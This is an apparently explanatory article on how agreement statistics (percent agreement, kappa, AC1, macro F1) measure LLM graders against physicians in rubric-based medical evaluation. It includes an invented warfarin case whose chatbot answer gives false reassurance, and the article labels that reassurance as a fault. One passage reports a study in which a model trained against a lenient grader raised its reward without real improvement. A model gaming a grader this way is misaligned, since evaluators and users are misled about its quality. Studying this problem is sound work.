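# Agreement Statistics and Human-Expert Ceilings for Criterion-Level Grading

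## Grading a response one criterion at a time

Criterion-level grading scores the answers that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give to open-ended questions. Experts list what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid, because a medical question, for example, rarely has one correct wording that a computer could check for. A second language model, the grader, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and these decisions add up to a score. The score is only reliable if the decisions are, so developers compare a sample of them with experts' decisions. Counting matches alone can mislead, because in many data sets most criteria get the same decision, and because experts often disagree with one another.

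### Rubrics, criteria and points

The list of items is called a rubric. The idea comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, while an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each of several qualities, such as accuracy or clarity. An atomic rubric, the kind that criterion-level grading needs, breaks quality into single statements that a response either meets or does not meet. Each statement is a criterion, and the verdict on it, from a person or a grader, is a label, "met" or "not met".

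Most rubrics also attach a point weight to each criterion. HealthBench, the best-known physician-written rubric set, gives positive weights to desirable content and negative weights to errors and safety risks, according to *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench. A criterion with a negative weight, called a negative criterion, describes a fault, so a response that meets it loses points.

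An invented case shows how the parts fit together. A user writes that her father, who is 68 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, fell and hit his head an hour ago. He has a mild headache but otherwise feels fine, and she wants to know whether she can give him ibuprofen. The chatbot advises against ibuprofen, because together with warfarin it raises the risk of bleeding, and suggests paracetamol instead. It tells her to call an ambulance if he vomits or becomes confused. It then adds that a man who feels fine an hour after a fall has no bleeding in the brain and can stay at home. A physician's rubric for the case might have four criteria:

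| | Criterion | Points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the user to take her father to an emergency department now, even though he feels fine | +10 | not met |
| 2 | Advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk with warfarin | +6 | met |
| 3 | Names warning signs that call for an ambulance, such as vomiting or confusion | +4 | met |
| 4 | States that feeling fine after the fall rules out bleeding in the brain | −8 | met |

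The usual case score is the sum of the points of the criteria met, divided by the maximum positive points:

case score = (points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

Here the response earns 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, a case score of 0.10. Without the false reassurance it would have scored 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50. The denominator counts only positive points, so a response that meets the three positive criteria and avoids the fault scores 1. *PanCanBench* (2026) uses the same rule for pancreatic cancer questions and multiplies the result by 100. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Chinese legal questions, with weights from −10 to 10.

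A response that met only criterion 4 would score −8 ÷ 20 = −0.40, and benchmarks differ in how they handle negative scores. According to Hisada and colleagues, HealthBench averages a model's case scores and then clips the average to between 0 and 1. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from cases in online medical communities, clips each case score before averaging. If a model scores 0.60 on one case and −0.40 on another, the same labels give 0.10 under the first method and 0.30 under the second.

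### What "met" means on a negative criterion

Graders and people most easily go wrong on criterion 4. The label records whether the statement is true of the response, not whether the response is good. The grading prompt that Hisada and colleagues adopted from HealthBench explains this with examples. On a criterion such as "is overly verbose", a good response should be labeled "not met". A grader that confused the two would label criterion 4 "not met" because the advice is bad, and that one mistake would raise the case score from 0.10 to 0.50.

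Under the same prompt, a response must satisfy every part of a criterion, but items after "such as" or "including" are only examples, so criterion 3 does not require both vomiting and confusion. Rubric writers can save the grader some of this work by limiting each criterion to one requirement. *LexRubric*'s experts had to do this, so citing a legal provision and applying it to the facts became separate items.

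A criterion's weight sometimes has the wrong sign. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducted 8 points from a response for telling the user what to do while waiting for emergency services. Because this advice is desirable, they changed the weight to +8. Even if a grader and a physician agreed perfectly on whether a response gave the advice, the original weight would have moved the score in the wrong direction, so agreement on labels doesn't show that the points are correct.

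Some designs avoid negative criteria. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, uses only positive weights and reports the weighted share of criteria satisfied on a scale from 0 to 100. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a category for pitfalls but words it positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that "met" is always good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative wording but changes the formula. A response earns the points of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault, and the denominator counts all points regardless of sign. The warfarin response would then score (6 + 4) ÷ 28, or about 0.36. An empty response would score 8 ÷ 28, or about 0.29, because it says nothing false, whereas the usual rule gives it 0. Case scores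 from different rubric sets are therefore hard to compare. The labels are also hard to compare, for a reason explained below.

### Where the labels go

Criterion-level grading is used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models. Yan and colleagues scored 38 models on 2,756 cases with 16,702 criteria. Grading every model once on every criterion takes about 635,000 labels, far more than physicians could supply at reasonable cost. The labels came from one grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which two physicians checked on a sample of 50 cases with 292 criteria.

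The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and training makes responses like the higher-reward ones more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, which is the numerator of the case score when the criterion scores are 0 or 1. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model this way on about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and 7 to 20 criteria per rubric. In the variant where the grader judges each criterion separately, each use of a prompt generates 112 to 320 labels, which no physician sees as they are produced.

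On a benchmark, a wrong label changes a model's score, but if the errors affect all models equally, their ranking may not change. In training, however, a model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

Before training a model, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate graders with the majority vote of three stronger models on responses to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-5 gave the same label as the majority on 92.6% of criteria, the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Almost all of Qwen's errors were too lenient. Of all its labels, 37.1% were "met" where the majority said "not met", and only 1.0% were the reverse. When the team then trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose, but much of the gain did not appear when the stronger judges did the grading. Typical grading mistakes were accepting a response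 that satisfied only part of a criterion and crediting a statement that the response only implied.

The reference in that comparison was a panel of models, so the percentages show how much a grader differs from better graders. Measuring how much it differs from physicians requires physicians' labels. Experts label some responses on the same criteria as the grader, without seeing the grader's labels, and someone compares the two sets. For *PanCanBench*, two oncology fellows independently graded 424 criteria from 40 questions, which allowed comparisons of the grader with each fellow and of the fellows with each other.

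### The base rate and the two-way table

The base rate is the share of labels that are "met", and it helps to know it before comparing two sets of labels. When it is far from one half, the labels are imbalanced. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report a base rate of 77.0% among 60,896 physician labels. The base rate was 48.2%, close to balance, in the physician decisions that Hisada and colleagues used to check their graders.

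The base rate depends on how good the responses are, how demanding the criteria are, and how the criteria are worded. In the warfarin case, three of the four labels are "met". Rewording criterion 4 as "Does not state that feeling fine rules out bleeding" changes its label to "not met" and leaves two of four met, even though the response and everyone's opinion of it are the same. Labels from a rubric set with negative criteria are not directly comparable with labels from a set with only positive wording, because the same judgments can produce different base rates and several agreement statistics are sensitive to the base rate.

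A two-way table can be used to compare two raters on a criterion. Its four cells hold the number of responses that both raters marked as met, both marked as not met, only the first marked as met, and only the second marked as met. The raters can be two physicians, or a physician and a grader.

Suppose a developer collects 100 responses to the warfarin question from various models, and two physicians, A and B, independently judge each of them on criterion 2, the advice against ibuprofen. Most models get this right, so most labels are "met". The counts are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic:

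| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: not met** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both physicians label 85 of the 100 responses "met" and 5 "not met". They disagree on the other 10, and each physician labels five of those "met". The totals in the margins are therefore 90 "met" labels for each physician, a base rate of 90%, so neither is stricter overall.

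The two physicians give the same label to 90 of the 100 responses in the table, but they agree much less on which responses fail. Physician A finds ten responses that do not meet the criterion, and physician B agrees on only five of them. For a safety criterion, the failing responses matter most. A grader that labelled every response "met" without reading it would also match physician A on 90 responses.

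Researchers have not settled on which statistic should summarise the table. *PanCanBench* reports both Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives. Yan and colleagues use a different chance-corrected coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for agreement between their physicians on the quality of the data, and a version of F1 for the grader. The choice of statistic can determine whether agreement looks high or low. When pairs of physicians reviewed the wording of the criteria for *JHealthBench-L*, they gave the same rating 93.7% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa was close to zero. Hisada and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how few of the ratings reported a problem.

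The second question is what value of the chosen statistic counts as good. The two physicians disagree on ten of the 100 responses, so no grader can agree with both of them on every response. Graders are usually compared with the expert ceiling, which is the agreement that experts reach with each other or with a reference. If a grader gives the same label as physician A on 88 of the 100 responses, it is close to expert level, because physician B matches A on 90. The same 88 would be a poor result on a criterion where two physicians agree on 99 of 100 responses.

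## Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and other chance corrections

The simplest summary of a two-way table is percent agreement, the share of judgments on which two raters give the same label. Most alternatives adjust this figure for the agreement that the raters could reach by chance, but statisticians define "chance" in different ways. The common formulas give nearly the same value when about half of the labels are "met". On an imbalanced criterion, one formula can give 0 and another 0.89 for the same table.

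In the earlier example, physicians A and B judged 100 responses on the advice against ibuprofen. Their table can be written as (85, 5, 5, 5), which lists in order the number of responses that both marked "met", only A marked "met", only B marked "met", and both marked "not met".

### Percent agreement

For the two physicians, percent agreement is (85 + 5) ÷ 100 = 0.90. This is easy to understand, but its lowest possible value depends on the base rates. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) points out that two raters who each label 90% of responses "met" must agree on at least 80% of them. With 100 responses, each rater labels ten "not met". If the two sets of ten don't overlap, the raters disagree on 20 responses, and the table is (80, 10, 10, 0).

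The textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* gives a more extreme example, in which two radiologists each rate five of 200 X-rays as abnormal but pick entirely different ones. They still agree on the 190 X-rays that neither picked, so their percent agreement is 95%.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take the base rates into account. It compares percent agreement with the agreement expected from two raters who label independently, each at their own base rate:

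kappa = (percent agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If A labels a share *a* of the responses "met" and B a share *b*, then

chance agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Each physician labels 90% of the responses "met". If they labelled independently, they would agree on "met" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the responses and on "not met" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Their observed agreement is 0.90, which is 8 of the 18 percentage points from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

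Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every response and 0 when they agree only as often as independent raters would. It is negative when they agree less often than that.

Now suppose the physicians judge 100 responses on a harder criterion, which about half meet, and the table is (45, 5, 5, 45). They again disagree on 10 responses, so percent agreement is still 0.90. Chance agreement falls to 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

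### Why kappa falls when most labels are "met"

The reason is easier to see when the formula uses disagreement:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If both raters label independently with the same base rate *p* of "met", the first says "met" and the second "not met" with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely. Expected disagreement is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.50 when *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. As it shrinks, the same ten disagreements become larger relative to the number expected by chance.

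*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, demonstrates this by keeping both kinds of disagreement at 5 and moving responses from one kind of agreement to the other. Percent agreement is 0.90 in every column below:

| Base rate of both raters | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way table | (45, 5, 5, 45) | (65, 5, 5, 25) | (75, 5, 5, 15) | (85, 5, 5, 5) | (90, 5, 5, 0) |
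| Expected disagreement | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.095 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

Many researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, credit Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing it in 1990, along with a related paradox about unequal base rates.

Whether the fall is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, analyses two raters who are equally accurate on cases with and without a trait and whose errors are independent. Their percent agreement stays the same however common the trait is, but kappa does not. If both raters label a share *c* of responses correctly and a share *t* of responses truly meets the criterion, Gwet's equation becomes

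kappa = (2*c* − 1)² *t*(1 − *t*) ÷ [(2*c* − 1)² *t*(1 − *t*) + (1 − percent agreement) ÷ 2]

As *t* approaches 1, kappa approaches 0, even for excellent raters. For two physicians who each label 95% of responses correctly, the formula gives these values:

| Responses that truly meet the criterion | Percent agreement | Kappa | Share of a physician's "not met" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
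| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 84% |

The fall in kappa reflects a real change, which the last column shows. When 95% of responses meet the criterion, a physician who is wrong 5% of the time produces as many false "not met" labels as true ones. A second physician will seldom confirm the false ones, so kappa is low. Gwet nonetheless considers the fall a fault of kappa, because the physicians are equally skilled in every row.

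Kappa therefore depends on the set of responses as well as on the raters. Equally good raters may have a kappa of 0.45 on one rubric set and 0.81 on another. It is safer to compare the kappa between a grader and a physician with the kappa between two physicians on the same responses.

### Unequal base rates

Kappa can also rise when one rater is stricter than the other and percent agreement stays the same, although most people expect it to fall. Suppose two physicians agree on 60 of 100 responses and each labels half of them "met", as in the table (30, 20, 20, 30). Chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. In the table (30, 40, 0, 30) they also agree on 60 responses, but A labels 70 "met" and B only 30. Chance agreement is now 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42, and kappa rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.58 = 0.31.

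Raters with different base rates would agree less often by chance, so the same percent agreement is further above chance. If the average of the two base rates stays fixed, a difference of *d* between them lowers chance agreement by *d*² ÷ 2. Here *d* is 0.40, so chance agreement falls by 0.08. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves in general that, at a fixed percent agreement, kappa is lower for raters with similar base rates than for raters with different ones.

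The effect is small when agreement is high. If the disagreements between physicians A and B all ran in one direction, as in (85, 10, 0, 5), kappa would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46. Still, a grader can have a high kappa and be systematically more lenient than the physician, and readers can only check this if the paper gives both base rates.

### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Scott's pi, which is five years older than Cohen's kappa, has the same form but gives both raters their average base rate *p*:

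chance agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Cohen's formula uses a separate probability of "met" for each rater, while Scott's uses one overall probability that a randomly chosen rater labels a randomly chosen case "met" (*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, 2002).

When the base rates are equal, pi and kappa are identical, so pi is also 0.44 for physicians A and B and 0.80 on the balanced criterion. When the base rates differ, pi is lower than kappa, because a difference in strictness does not reduce Scott's chance agreement. In the example with base rates of 70% and 30%, kappa is 0.31 and pi stays at 0.20. Pi suits raters who are supposed to be interchangeable, such as members of a panel trained on the same instructions.

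Fleiss' kappa extends the method to three or more raters. Despite the name, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Percent agreement becomes the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the responses:

agreement on one response = [*m*(*m* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)] ÷ [*r*(*r* − 1)]

Here *r* is the number of raters, of whom *m* say "met" and *n* say "not met". With three physicians, a 2–1 split gives (2 + 0) ÷ 6 = 1/3, because one of the three pairs agrees. Suppose all three label 80 responses "met" and 5 "not met", and split 2–1 for "met" on the other 15. Average agreement is (80 + 5 + 15 × 1/3) ÷ 100 = 0.90. The base rate of "met" over all 300 labels is also 0.90, so chance agreement is 0.82 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44.

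Krippendorff's alpha, a standard coefficient in content analysis, is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. For expected disagreement, one pools all the labels and asks how often two different labels drawn from the pool would disagree. If *M* of *N* labels are "met", the answer is

expected disagreement = 2*M*(*N* − *M*) ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Physicians A and B gave 200 labels, of which 180 are "met", so expected disagreement is 2 × 180 × 20 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.181. Observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181 = 0.447, compared with 0.444 for Scott's pi. The values differ because alpha calculates expected disagreement by drawing pairs of labels without replacement, while pi draws with replacement. The difference becomes negligible in large samples.

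Alpha also works when raters skip some responses, which is common when physicians label different parts of a data set. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) offers a way to calculate it that is about as simple as the procedure for Fleiss' coefficient, despite alpha's reputation for difficult calculations. Pi, Fleiss' kappa and alpha all fall on an imbalanced criterion, as Cohen's kappa does, so switching among them does not remove the paradox.

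### PABAK and AC1

PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed it in 1993, and its formula ignores the base rates altogether:

PABAK = 2 × percent agreement − 1

PABAK is the value kappa's formula gives if chance agreement is always 0.50, as if both raters flipped a fair coin for every response. It is 0.80 both for physicians A and B and on the balanced criterion. PABAK always ranks graders in the same order as percent agreement because it is percent agreement on another scale. Holley and Guilford's 1964 G-index has the same formula when there are two labels.

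According to Shankar and Bangdiwala, the inventors of PABAK wanted researchers to report two more numbers alongside kappa. The prevalence index is the share of responses that both raters label "met" minus the share that both label "not met". For physicians A and B, it is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. The bias index is the difference between the raters' base rates, which is 0 here. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that few papers report several indices.

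For AC1, Gwet instead assumes that a rater who is certain about a case labels it correctly and that an uncertain rater flips a fair coin. Two raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them flips a coin. Their labels then match half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of cases in which at least one rater flips a coin.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from the labels. Pure guessing would make about half of them "met", and Gwet treats a very uneven split as a sign that there was little guessing. If *p* is the average base rate, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every label is the same. Half of this gives

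AC1 = [percent agreement − 2*p*(1 − *p*)] ÷ [1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)]

For physicians A and B, the chance term 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. On the balanced criterion, the chance term is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa and PABAK.

A little algebra shows how closely these coefficients are related. If *I* is the prevalence index,

Scott's pi = (PABAK − *I*²) ÷ (1 − *I*²)

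AC1 = (PABAK + *I*²) ÷ (1 + *I*²)

Pi and AC1 can both be calculated from PABAK and the imbalance *I*. Pi is (PABAK − *I*²) ÷ (1 − *I*²) and AC1 is (PABAK + *I*²) ÷ (1 + *I*²), so imbalance lowers pi and raises AC1. When PABAK and *I* are both 0.80, pi is (0.80 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0.44 and AC1 is (0.80 + 0.64) ÷ 1.64 = 0.88.

### A grader that always answers "met"

A simple way to test any of these statistics is to compute it for a grader that labels every response "met" without reading it. This grader's table with physician A is (90, 0, 10, 0). For comparison, suppose a second grader reads the responses and produces the table (83, 7, 5, 5). Like physician B, it finds five of the ten responses that physician A failed, but it also fails seven that A passed.

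| | Physicians A and B (85, 5, 5, 5) | Balanced criterion (45, 5, 5, 45) | Grader that reads (83, 7, 5, 5) | Always-"met" grader (90, 0, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

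On percent agreement, PABAK and AC1, the grader that reads nothing scores higher than the one that reads. On AC1 it also scores slightly higher than physician B. The average of its base rate and physician A's is 0.95, so the chance term is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905 = 0.89. A developer who set the expert ceiling at the physicians' AC1 of 0.88 would conclude that this grader had reached expert level.

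Kappa is 0 because the grader's label carries no information about the physician's. A grader with a base rate of 1 would agree with physician A on 90% of responses by chance, and this grader's observed agreement is no higher. Pi and alpha are slightly negative because the grader is also more lenient than the physician.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, because it varies less than kappa as the base rate changes. It is the sum of the squared counts of the two kinds of agreement, divided by the sum, over both labels, of the product of the two raters' totals. Bangdiwala's B is also higher for the always-"met" grader, at 90² ÷ (90 × 100 + 10 × 0) = 0.90, than for physicians A and B, at (85² + 5²) ÷ (90 × 90 + 10 × 10) = 0.88. A coefficient that stays close to percent agreement on imbalanced labels will also stay high for a grader that always gives the more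 common label.

### The dispute over AC1

Researchers usually choose AC1 because they have obtained, or might obtain, a kappa value that seems absurd. In a typical case, Hisada and colleagues' reviewers gave the same rating 93.7% of the time, but kappa was near zero. Gwet's own example is a table of 125 participants (118, 5, 2, 0) with 94.4% agreement. Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests, while AC1 is 0.94.

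Gwet also tested the coefficients in a simulation where 95% of cases had the trait and each rater guessed on 5% of cases. Gwet defined true reliability as the share of cases on which the raters agree without guessing, after removing all chance agreements from the count. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below this value, depending on the sample size, and AC1 was within 1% of it. When one of the raters guessed on 20% of cases, kappa was 56% to 60% too low and AC1 was about 1% to 2% too low.

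Xie (2013) compares kappa and AC1 on binary data and calls AC1 the better alternative. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in milk teeth, relies on AC1 because one kind of line was so common, but also reports a version of kappa. Yan and colleagues chose AC1 for their physicians' ratings in *LiveMedBench*. Visitors to the *Inter-Rater Reliability Repository*, the website of Gwet's own company, AgreeStat Analytics, can edit a two-way table and see kappa fall sharply while AC1 "stays honest". Vach and Gerke counted 3 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They also mention a letter to a journal's editor that criticised researchers for using kappa instead of AC1.

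Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 does not measure the same thing as kappa. Their main objection is that its chance term, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two independent raters with the same base rate disagree, as in the derivation of kappa above. For physicians A and B, kappa compares the observed agreement of 0.90 with an expected agreement of 0.82, while AC1 compares it with an expected disagreement of 0.18. As labels become more imbalanced, chance agreement becomes more likely, but the chance term in AC1 becomes smaller.

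AC1 can therefore be close to 1 even when two raters label independently, in which case kappa is 0 by construction. A grader that labelled a random 90% of responses "met" would agree with physician A on 82% of them on average, for an AC1 of 0.78. AC1 can also be high when agreement is as low as the raters' label frequencies allow. For the table (80, 10, 10, 0), where the raters never agree that a response fails, Vach and Gerke calculate an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

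Vach and Gerke also reject the simulation evidence. Gwet defined the true value within the same model of certainty and guessing that AC1 is derived from, so AC1 comes closest to it, as expected. They do not rule out a separate role for AC1, perhaps with its own scale for interpretation, but they find it counterintuitive to compare agreement with expected disagreement.

Much of the dispute is about whether the coefficient should describe the raters or their labels. In Gwet's model, true reliability depends only on how often the raters guess. Two physicians who each guess on 10% of responses, and so label 95% correctly, have a true reliability of 0.90 at every base rate. AC1 is 0.81 when half the responses meet the criterion and 0.89 when 99% do, so it is closest to the true value where kappa is lowest. Over the same range, however, the share of their "not met" labels that are wrong rises from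 5% to 84%. Someone assessing how careful the physicians are may prefer a figure that ignores this change, but it matters to anyone who relies on the labels to find unsafe answers.

Gwet's example can be read in the same two ways. The raters gave seven negative ratings in total, but never both rated the same participant negative. They agree in almost every case that the participant has the trait, but the table contains no evidence that they can identify anyone who lacks it.

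Gwet's model has a further problem when the graders are language models, because it assumes that every error comes from a random guess, with "met" and "not met" equally likely. If most responses meet the criterion, most of these errors will be too strict, labelling good responses "not met". But in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were too lenient. A grader that always answers "met" never guesses, yet it is wrong about every failing response, which Gwet's model does not allow for. Gwet's assumptions are more plausible for two physicians who are usually sure and occasionally unsure.

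### Verbal bands

Many papers describe coefficients in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Above zero, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect beyond that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the limits were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, though they considered the scale a useful guide. The statistician Douglas Altman later published a variant in which the top band is "very good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, prints both scales and warns that they are of little help in interpreting the clinical meaning of an assessment.

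Even for kappa, fixed bands are misleading when base rates vary. The two physicians who label 95% of responses correctly would have almost perfect agreement when half the responses meet the criterion, moderate agreement when 95% do, and slight agreement when 99% do. A developer could move up a band by adding worse responses to the sample, without changing the raters.

The problem is worse when researchers apply the bands to AC1, which is nearly always higher than kappa on imbalanced labels. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, applies them to both coefficients. For one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565, or "moderate", and AC1 was 0.757, or "substantial". *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, from the Norwegian tonsil surgery register,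 also uses one scale for both, and relies on AC1 and percent agreement where kappa and AC1 differ. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because Landis and Koch designed it for kappa. On that scale, the always-"met" grader's AC1 of 0.89 would count as "almost perfect" agreement.

### Which statistic for an imbalanced criterion

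Percent agreement is the right statistic for showing how many of a grader's labels a physician would change. At 0.90, the physician would change one in ten. The baseline for comparison is a grader that always gives the more common label, which also reaches 0.90 when the physician says "met" 90% of the time. PABAK adds no information to this comparison.

Kappa is more useful for checking whether a grader can tell responses that meet a criterion from those that fail it. In the table above, the grader that reads the responses has a kappa of 0.39, close to the physicians' 0.44, although its percent agreement is lower than that of the always-"met" grader. Scott's pi is the better choice if a difference in strictness should count against the grader. With more than two raters or missing labels, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice.

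These chance-corrected figures need large samples, because on an imbalanced criterion they depend on a handful of failing responses. An approximate standard error for kappa, given in the online notes *Kappa Variations*, is

√[percent agreement × (1 − percent agreement) ÷ *n*] ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where *n* is the number of responses. For physicians A and B this is 0.03 ÷ 0.18 = 0.17, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. On the balanced criterion the standard error is 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92. In Gwet's simulation with 100 cases, of which 95% had the trait, the variance of kappa was about 35 times that of AC1. The stability of AC1 is a real advantage for describing a group of physicians if guessing is the main source of their errors. It is no evidence that a grader can find failing responses.

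None of these coefficients shows which label the raters agree on. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that clinicians need a separate figure for each label, which it calls specific agreement. For "not met", this is twice the number of responses that both raters labeled "not met", divided by the total number of "not met" labels they gave. Physicians A and B each gave ten such labels and agreed on five responses, which gives 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50. For "met", the figure is 170 ÷ 180 = 0.94. The always-"met" grader has 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met". If one rater is the reference, the two figures are the F1 scores for the two labels, and their average is macro F1.

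## Macro F1, balanced accuracy and the two kinds of error

Several medical rubric papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Unlike percent agreement, it penalises a grader that always gives the more common label. However, it depends on the base rate, as Scott's pi does, and it doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict.

### F1 for each label

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. If physician A is the reference, a grader's precision for "met" is the share of its "met" labels that A also gave, and its recall is the share of A's "met" labels that the grader also gave. F1 equals the specific agreement described above, which is twice the number of responses to which both raters give the label, divided by the total number of times they use it.

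The grader that reads the responses has the table (83, 7, 5, 5). It gave 88 "met" labels and physician A gave 90, so its F1 for "met" is 166 ÷ 178 = 0.93. Its F1 for "not met" is 10 ÷ 22 = 0.45, and its macro F1 is 0.69.

| Compared with physician A | Physician B | Grader that reads | Always-"met" grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for "met" | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
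| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The always-"met" grader ranks last on macro F1 but would rank first on the F1 for "met" alone, because that formula ignores responses that both raters mark "not met".

Some papers use the name macro F1 for a different statistic. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes a version that averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The versions can differ by as much as 0.5. For a strict grader with the table (50, 40, 0, 10), the usual macro F1 is 0.52 and the other version is 0.68. One team in a language-processing competition trained its model without knowing that the organisers were using the other version.

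### Why medical rubric papers use macro F1

Papers appear to use macro F1 mainly because earlier work did. Yan and colleagues say that they follow HealthBench and give no further reason. Hisada and colleagues also take the statistic from HealthBench's evaluation of graders, but call it balanced F1. Using the same statistic makes it easier to compare a new grader with earlier ones, but only if the base rates are similar.

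Researchers in other fields also tend to choose macro F1 by convention. Opitz reviewed 42 papers on language-processing competitions and found that macro F1 was the most common statistic. Almost three quarters of the papers gave no reason for their choice of statistic, or only that it was standard. Authors who give another reason often say that their labels are imbalanced or that every label should have equal weight.

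This is a good reason to prefer macro F1 to percent agreement or to F1 for "met" alone. But weighting the two F1 scores equally does not remove the effect of the base rate. Each score includes precision, and the precision of "not met" falls when failing responses are rare.

### Macro F1 is Scott's pi on another scale

For a single two-way table, macro F1 and Scott's pi contain the same information:

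macro F1 = (1 + Scott's pi) ÷ 2

To prove this, let *d* be the share of responses on which the raters disagree and *m* the average of their base rates. Their "met" labels add up to 2*m* as a share of the responses. Each response that both label "met" contributes two of these labels, and each disagreement contributes one. The labels on which they agree therefore make up 2*m* − *d*, and

F1 for "met" = (2*m* − *d*) ÷ 2*m* = 1 − *d* ÷ 2*m*

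By the same argument,

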